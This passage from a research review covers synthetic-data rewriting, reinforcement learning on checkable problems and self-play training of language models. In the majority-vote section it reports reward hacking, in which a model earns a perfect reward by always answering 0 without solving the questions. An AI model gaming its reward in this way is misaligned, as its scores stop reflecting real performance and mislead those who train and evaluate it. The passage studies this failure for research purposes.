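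They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model in two settings, one with 10 billion distinct tokens and 200 billion training tokens, and the other with 50 billion and one trillion. In both, training on the original and generated documents together beat 20 passes over the originals, and achieved a significant part of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. The generated documents went beyond paraphrase, often presenting the source's central idea in a different form.

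This is probably the best evidence that the gains don't depend on a stronger teacher. But unlike Roberts and colleagues, Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training tokens and didn't count the compute used to generate the documents, which puts repetition at a disadvantage.

### Learning from a stronger rewriter

Several other studies used generators that were stronger than the models they trained. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used a generator with 7 billion parameters to produce training text for models with 100 million to 3 billion. It compared more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training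 on natural text, and training on generated textbooks alone gave notably worse results on many subjects. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also used an outside generator. It turned mathematical web pages into training material for models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. According to Roberts and colleagues, the generator had 123 billion parameters and the trained models had 1 billion to 8 billion. Performance followed a regular scaling law but levelled off at about 300 billion generated tokens. Because the generator was so much larger than the trained models, this curve is weak evidence of how far a model could improve by itself.

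In 2026, Tian Qin, Kimia Hamidieh and David Alvarez-Melis estimated how much a rewritten token is worth compared with a fresh one. According to Roberts and colleagues, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters using paraphrases from SmolLM2. The paraphrases helped less as models grew, and the fitted trend implied that they would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

Roberts and colleagues' largest experiment contradicts that projection. Natural text was plentiful, and the instruction-trained version of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrote the rewrites. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 percent at 10²² FLOPs. At 10²² FLOPs, a 22-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 0.983, compared with 1.061 when trained on natural text alone. The scaling law predicted the result to within 1.1 percent from runs that used at most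 1/33 of the compute.

The 22-billion-parameter model also had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 test sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. So a rewriter's performance doesn't strictly limit the models that learn from it. The new model's larger size, about 13 times the rewriter's, and its mostly natural training text help explain this result. The version trained without rewrites already beat the rewriter on six sources. Instruction training had also made the rewriter worse at predicting ordinary text. Compared with SmolLM2 before that training, the new model was better on only three sources.

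Some of the improvement clearly came from the rewriter's own training. SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including specialised mathematics and code that the new model's corpus mostly lacked. At 10²² FLOPs, replacing all the natural text with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53. Gains like these aren't reliably available to a closed system, because they depend on knowledge from outside its corpus.

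### Why a new version can help

The data processing inequality implies that rewriting a document can't add facts missing from both the corpus and the rewriter. But a model doesn't learn everything in a text from one pass, and repeated passes increasingly teach it the exact words. A rewritten version gives it different predictions to train on.

Suppose one page in a corpus includes the sentence "Mercury has no moons". Every pass over that page trains the model to continue the same few words. A rewrite might turn the sentence into the question "How many moons does Mercury have?", so the model practises retrieving the fact to answer it. Another rewrite might pair the question "Which planets have no moons?" with the answer "Mercury and Venus", if the rewriter has learned about Venus from a different page. That answer adds no new information to the corpus, but it combines two facts that no single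 page connected.

Yang and colleagues think links between documents explain much of their method's success. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as a separate sample, so the model gets little direct practice at relating documents, such as a paper and the code based on it. Their generator learns these relations from pairs of documents, then writes them into new documents that a model can train on one at a time. Text from a model of the same size also helped in Kim and colleagues' distillation experiments.

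Rewrites can also make the training text more like the test text. In the theory behind E(R), rewrites can't lower the floor if the test text has the same distribution as the natural corpus. They help only if the test includes material that the corpus covers poorly. The results with SmolLM2 partly fit this explanation. For code, the estimated long-run best share of rewrites was about 89 percent. For Wikipedia and two collections of ordinary web pages, the best share stayed at zero across the range of compute that Roberts and colleagues tested.

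A better original corpus therefore leaves less for rewriting to improve. When Roberts and colleagues switched from educational pages to DCLM, a web corpus that already gave lower losses, the estimated best share fell from 33 to 8 percent, and the reduction in the floor shrank from 0.083 to 0.006. These figures exclude the compute used for generation and come from small models, but they are a reason not to apply one corpus's best mixture to another.

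Rewriting can also add falsehoods. The examples that Roberts and colleagues published include arithmetic mistakes, invented details and a biology passage that contradicts its source. In one example, the source page gives 2001 as the year an African development programme was adopted, and SmolLM2's version adds that the programme's founders created it in 1999, a date that isn't on the page. Nobody measured how common such errors were, and they would barely affect average loss.

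### Repeating the process

If a better model also wrote better training text, a system could use each improved model to rewrite the corpus for the next. Roberts and colleagues didn't test this. They generated their rewrites only once, before training the final model.

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, studied whether such a loop was likely to work. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrase a small collection of documents, then trained the same model on the rephrased versions. Its accuracy on questions about those documents improved by 16.6 percent, compared with at most 3.5 percent from training on the originals. Accuracy kept rising after hundreds of versions of each document, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of versions by a constant factor.

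The method was much less effective when the questions weren't written for the documents. Training on rephrased anatomy textbooks raised the model's score on an anatomy exam by at most 3.0 percent. Letting the model look up passages from the same books raised the score by 12.6 percent, so the books contained useful information that the model hadn't learned from the rephrased text.

Replacing a 3-billion-parameter rewriter with an 8-billion-parameter one improved the 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 3.8 percent. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2 percent. Training the rewriter on the documents first made no clear difference.

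Roberts and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter. When the training set contained only rewrites, the stronger rewriter closed about half the gap in loss between a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one. In the best mixtures, it closed at most 22 percent of the gap and in one case widened it slightly.

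Given these results, a compounding loop looks unlikely for simple rewriting, since a fairly weak rewriter provides most of the benefit. Kotha and colleagues suspect that rephrasing is too easy a task for extra knowledge to make much difference. They leave open whether another way of generating text would keep improving as the model does.

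## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of checkable problems

A model that rewrites its corpus isn't told which sentences are wrong. On mathematics and programming problems, a verifier can check the model's work, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at such problems, using the verifier's results as feedback. The set of problems stays fixed, so extra compute goes toward more attempts at the same problems.

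### How verdicts become training

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

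Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. This is crude, because a wrong answer may contain good steps and a correct one may contain useless steps. But over many answers, the steps that tend to lead to correct results gain the most probability.

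If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is under 2 percent. Such rare solutions almost never earn a reward, which is the coverage problem Schaul describes.

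The best-known example of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it was rewarded for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The model had no human-written solutions to copy. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, although the reward didn't depend on length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 3.75 percent of the compute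 used for pretraining.

R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and switched between languages, faults that checking the final answer doesn't catch. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained the next version, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It later added training on other kinds of writing and another round of reinforcement learning to match human preferences. These steps all brought in outside data, so the part of the method that used no new data improved only what the verifier could check.

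### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. In most of their runs, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. They kept another 1,000 problems from the same collection for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of correct answers. The results fitted the formula

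R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. For this set-up, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the model should therefore have made

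1 / (1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70) ≈ 0.93

or 93 percent of its total gain. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute.

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours add less than 5 percent of the total gain. Since the starting pass rate can't be below zero, they add at most 3 percentage points. Doubling the compute again would add less than one percentage point.

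Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its forecast closely matched the rest of the run. They estimated a ceiling of 0.645 from the first half and 0.655 from the whole run. The difference is well within the 0.02 error margin they found by repeating a smaller run three times. They had similar success predicting a 45,000 GPU-hour run of a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, from its first 16,000 GPU-hours.

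The amounts of compute make these forecasts look more impressive than they are, because both models had already made at least 90 percent of their gains, according to the fitted formula, when the forecasts began. The tests show that an experimenter can tell when a run is levelling off, but they don't show that an experimenter can estimate the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped formula with a straight line in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350. Over those 200 steps, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A steady gain for each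 doubling is therefore weak evidence that a run has no ceiling.

### Comparison with pretraining

Pretraining loss usually follows a power law, and the S-shaped curve has nearly the same form once C is much larger than C_mid:

A − R(C) ≈ (A − R₀) · (C_mid/C)^B

In the Chinchilla calculation with unlimited text, ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E. In reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, with the exponent B = 1.70, the same increase removes 98 percent of the gap between the pass rate and its ceiling. The pass rate therefore approaches its limit quickly and then barely improves.

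Part of the contrast arises because the Chinchilla figure applies when the model and the corpus both grow with the compute budget, whereas Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to one model and one set of problems. Pretraining also levels off if the text is fixed. The formulas also describe different quantities, since a pass rate can't exceed 1, while a model's loss on a hard token can be arbitrarily large.

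Khatri and colleagues also fitted an ordinary power law to the longest run. When fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every test problem. When the data started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, it predicted a ceiling of 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 both times. The choice of data favored the S-shaped curve somewhat, because Khatri and colleagues normally left out roughly the first pass over the problems, when the pass rate rises rapidly and almost in a straight line. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the curve's flat top than for its slow start.

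### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depended heavily on how the model was trained, and rounding errors had one of the largest effects. The system used one program to write answers and another to adjust the model, and rounding errors made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The problems and verifier were unchanged, so the original ceiling was due to a software fault rather than a limit on what the model could learn from them.

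Changing the formula that turns advantages into adjustments also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL, then varied its scale:

| Training run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| More answers in each training step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
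| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger steps slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling, so comparing only short runs would have led to choosing the worse options. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller one used, although it probably processed fewer answers per GPU-hour.

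Other choices, such as how to average the adjustments over answers of different lengths and how to scale the advantages, mostly affected the speed of learning. Letting the model write new answers while it trained on earlier ones left fewer processors idle and made learning much faster.

It isn't always clear whether a change affects speed or the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues list the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect speed, but in one of their experiments, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling. When they removed one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL method, the ceiling usually stayed within the error margin and only the speed changed. Several of the fixes may solve the same problem, so any one of them is unnecessary when the others are in place.

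Some methods became unstable before reaching a performance ceiling. A version of DeepSeek's method did so after about 6,000 GPU-hours. This instability was often linked to answers being cut off at the length limit. When 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off, performance usually declined and didn't recover without intervention.

These results fit Schaul's claim only loosely. With exact feedback, more training compute alone soon stopped helping, but a larger model or room for longer answers did help. Both add capacity, which the claim also requires. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap comes from coverage.

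The system also used external data. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a curated collection of worked reasoning, about 32 billion tokens over four passes, and the reinforcement learning problems came with correct answers. The test problems resembled the training problems, so the curves don't directly measure progress on other tasks. In runs with fewer answers per step, scores on separate tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse.

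### New ability or greater reliability

A model might improve its pass rate by learning to solve new problems, or by solving more consistently those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems are within the model's reach at all.

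Training can raise one and lower the other. In this invented example, a test has two problems, and the table gives the model's chance of solving each on a single attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better than the base models they started from when k was small, but worse when k was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and can't exceed it. Training on a stronger model's answers,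 by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

ProRL, another 2025 project, reached the opposite conclusion with longer training. As Khatri and colleagues summarise it, the project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and matched larger models on some tests. The project used periodic resets and other special measures to keep the long run stable, so training length wasn't the only difference from earlier work.

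Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of programming problems, adding some code to the mathematics training reversed the direction in which Qwen's pass@1,024 changed.

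They also compared the Qwen model's approaches before and after training on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from each version and had a language model group them by approach, such as checking every possibility or simplifying the problem with algebra. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search, which is usually much faster.

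That doesn't prove the approach was new to the model. If the base model used it once in 100 attempts, it would be missing from 85 percent of samples of 16. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that pass@k can rise or fall even if training only changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. At k = 1,024, the result depends mainly on problems with a success rate near one in a thousand. Raising that rate to one in a hundred makes success almost certain, and reducing it to one in a hundred thousand makes failure almost certain. But their mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that real training adds new ones.

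At high values of k, a model can also solve problems with short answers by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Some of the base models' success at high k may therefore be luck. Cheng and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Wen and others found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison. Coding problems are a better measure because a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by chance.

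The evidence suggests that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, at least in short runs, comes from making rare successes common, though it doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learning never lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Making rare successes common can still be a large gain. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in a thousand to one in two, it finds the answer 500 times faster on average, and Achille and Soatto measure the value of learning by this kind of speed-up. The higher success rate matters even more to a user who has no verifier and can't tell which of 1,024 answers is correct.

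Losing coverage is more serious for a system that has to keep improving by itself. Once the model stops using an unusual approach, the verifier can no longer reward it, even on a later problem that only that approach would solve. This may be one reason the curves flatten, though Khatri and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect.

### How many bits a verdict provides

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of training provides very little information for the compute it uses. He estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour than in pretraining.

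A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and it carries less if the result is predictable. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a right-or-wrong verdict on its answer carries an average of 1 bit of information when p is a half, but only 0.08 bits when p is one in a hundred. Pretraining provides the correct next token at every position. At a loss of 1.87 nats per token, each token carries 1.87/ln 2, or about 2.7 bits. That makes about 27,000 bits for 10,000 tokens of text, compared with an average of at most one bit for the verdict on a 10,000-token answer.

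Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token, because the model writes the answer (2N operations per token) before training on it (6N). That brings the ratio to about 36,000 for an answer with an even chance of being correct, and about 450,000 for one with a 1% chance. For a 500-token answer with an even chance, the ratio is about 1,800. The ratio grows with task length, so it matters most for work that takes hours or days to complete and check.

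The calculation overstates what pretraining teaches. Most of the 2.7 bits are unpredictable detail that no model could learn from. With the original Chinchilla constants, only 0.18 of the 1.87 nats per token, or about 0.26 bits, is above the loss of a perfect predictor. Counting only this part reduces the ratio from 36,000 to about 3,500.

Bits also differ in usefulness. Much of what a model has left to learn from web text is names, dates and turns of phrase. A verdict is about a solution the model has just tried, usually to a problem that it solves only some of the time, because a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong has no effect on training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4 percent as much compute as pretraining and raised its AIME score more than fourfold, which is hard to explain if all bits are equally useful.

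Khatri and colleagues' training set contains 52,000 problems. If each correct answer takes about ten bits to write down, the entire answer key holds 520,000 bits, or 65 kilobytes. The verdicts can't provide more information about the correct answers than the key contains, however many attempts the model makes. The model gains mostly stored computation, as in the multiplication table example, and a count of bits doesn't measure that.

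Learning from long answers still takes a lot of compute, because each verdict requires a whole answer and doesn't show which step was wrong. Feedback on individual steps would provide more information per answer, but it requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work, and such verifiers are usually less exact.

### GPT-4o and o3

Nearly all these experiments used small models. Evidence from larger ones comes from two articles in late 2026 about whether AI developers should use pretraining loss to set shared limits on progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses cover 13 models and were measured on a set of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for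 Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

Kaplan's main example compares the losses with Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these approximate figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
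| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The three have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a similar index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores 130 on Anthropic's index, so if the scales match, o3's lead over GPT-4o is slightly larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score.

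Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but comparing o1 with o3 isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI reports in *introducing o3 and o4 mini* that it used ten times more compute than before on both reinforcement learning and reasoning while answering, so the 6.5-point difference between the models reflects both increases. The AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI also fine-tuned its reasoning models on high-quality data, which would add outside information.

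Longer reasoning isn't an entirely separate cause, since reinforcement learning made R1-Zero's answers longer. But models may differ in how much they gain from it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at the evaluation group METR hypothesize that such differences could explain why trends in pretraining loss and in capability indices diverge.

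Other models also support the case for a large effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki thinks such methods mostly harness abilities that pretraining has already produced. The two views are compatible because a model can become far more reliable without solving any problem that was previously beyond it.

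The gains may also be narrower than they appear on a general index. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times faster than earlier models on three measures of capability, but these measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

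## Models that set and judge their own problems

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of useful ones, because a model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves. A system could instead write new problems as it improves, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. But the system also needs a way to tell whether an answer to each new problem is right. A program can check answers to some kinds of problem, but for others the only judge inside the system is the model itself.

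### Coding puzzles and a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write coding puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might square a number and add one, so that the input 3 gives the output 10. The system uses such puzzles for three kinds of task:

- predict the output from the program and the input
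- find an input that produces a given output
- write the program, given some inputs and outputs and a short description.

The model writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The system rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solutions. If the task is to find an input that gives 10, and both 3 and −3 do, either is accepted.

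The model earns a reward for each correct solution and a separate reward for each puzzle it proposes. If it solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the puzzle is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and zero if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The reward formula is meant to favour moderately difficult puzzles, but it gives the highest rewards for those the model can only just solve. The reward is 0.9 for a puzzle the model solves once in ten attempts and 0.5 for one it solves half the time. To encourage variety, the system shows the model some of its earlier puzzles and prompts it to write something different. The process began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

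Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and tested them on standard coding and mathematics problems.

| Parameters | Average score before | Average score after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |

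Larger models gained more, almost entirely in mathematics, although the puzzles were all about code. On tests similar to the puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. Zhao and colleagues didn't fit a curve or estimate a ceiling.

The 7-billion-parameter coding model probably had some of its mathematical ability before self-play. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, but the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size scores 37.0 after ordinary instruction training. Self-play may have taught the coding model to use knowledge from pretraining.

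The average of 50.4 beat the best earlier model of this size trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6. But that model had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same version, their model rose from 39.8 to 46.8, so training on 57,000 human-written problems still worked slightly better than training on self-made ones. Learning to propose puzzles also mattered less than one might expect, since the model still reached 45.4 when trained only to solve them.

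### Majority vote in place of a checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the outside checker as well. It starts with two copies of the same language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

If a share p of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

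1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. After some training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on these questions, with a reward for each answer that matches the majority. The two models repeat this cycle, taking turns to train.

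To measure how often the majority was right, Huang, Yu and colleagues compared it with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Iteration | Average mathematics score | Majority answers correct, according to GPT-4o | Majority answers correct, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
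| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, and the fourth reversed part of the gain. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved most in the first of its three iterations, rising from 49.2 to 53.4, then to 53.8 and 54.7.

The labels got worse because the questions became harder. The Solver saved after the first iteration answered 59 percent of the first set of questions correctly, but only 47 percent of the third. The Challenger was rewarded for finding questions that split the Solver's answers, and a vote is least reliable on those questions.

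Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation for the decline, though. Label accuracy fell at almost the same rate for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the smallest model peaked after one iteration and the largest after three. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that model collapse also contributes. Using one model for both roles made the results worse. Its score peaked after the first iteration, and by iteration three only a third of its majority answers were correct.

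### How a vote reinforces a shared error

The usual argument for majority voting assumes that errors are independent. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if independent answers are each right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough number of them is almost certainly right. If each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 75 percent of the time with 11 answers and 98 percent of the time with 101.

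By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when a model repeats one mistake more often than it gives the right answer. If it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent, the majority is right in 25 percent of votes with 11 answers and 2 percent of votes with 101.

Training then makes the winning answer more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, rewarding the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer to every question 60 percent of the time and one alternative 40 percent of the time, and that one of the two is always correct. This invented example shows what happens with very large votes:

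| Share of questions where the favourite answer is correct | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 48% | 40% |

On the easier questions, training by voting raises accuracy by 16 points. But before training, the model could find the right answer to every question within a few attempts, and afterward it never finds the right answer to 30 percent of them. Its answers to each question all agree, so it learns nothing from further votes. On the harder questions, training makes the model worse from the start. A system that moves from easy questions to harder ones could therefore improve, level off and then decline, as R-Zero did.

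Real votes are often more reliable than this, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer can win with a quarter of the votes if no wrong answer gets as many.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the gains from self-training. It trained a model on the model's own solutions, keeping only those whose final answers matched a target. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of several other models, or the true answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, these targets produced gains of 1.5, 4.5 and 5.5 points respectively. The other models helped because they made different mistakes, but they also brought in knowledge from outside the system. A closed system might get some of the same benefit from several models trained separately on one corpus, as in the ensembles that Kim and colleagues studied.

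A model can also earn the reward without solving anything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy under majority-vote training rose at first, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. After 846 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 0 both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct results, but its final answer was 0 every time, so the vote was unanimous and the reward was perfect.

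Damage of this kind may be fairly shallow. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed under majority voting did much worse on mathematics tests but about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. This may be because they had mainly learned to put a fixed answer at the end of otherwise sound reasoning. Models trained to be more confident, rather than to agree with a majority vote, got worse at coding and general knowledge too.

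*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why voting can still work much like a real checker. Each training step combines many problems, so unrelated errors in the votes can partly cancel out, but a shared error, such as a habit of answering 0, pushes the model in the same direction every time.

A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describes proposed safeguards that give less weight to uncertain votes or intervene when the correct answer seems to be disappearing from the model's attempts. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

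### The gap between judging and answering

A model can teach itself without an outside checker only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model writes many answers, judges each one, and discards those it judges to be wrong. The generation–verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

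For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it keeps 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the kept answers are correct, compared with half of all its answers, so the gap is about 17 points. If it kept the same share of both, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach it nothing about which were right.

A model that is 99 percent accurate can't have a gap of more than one point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, filtering adds 17 of a possible 50 points, so the relative gap is about a third.

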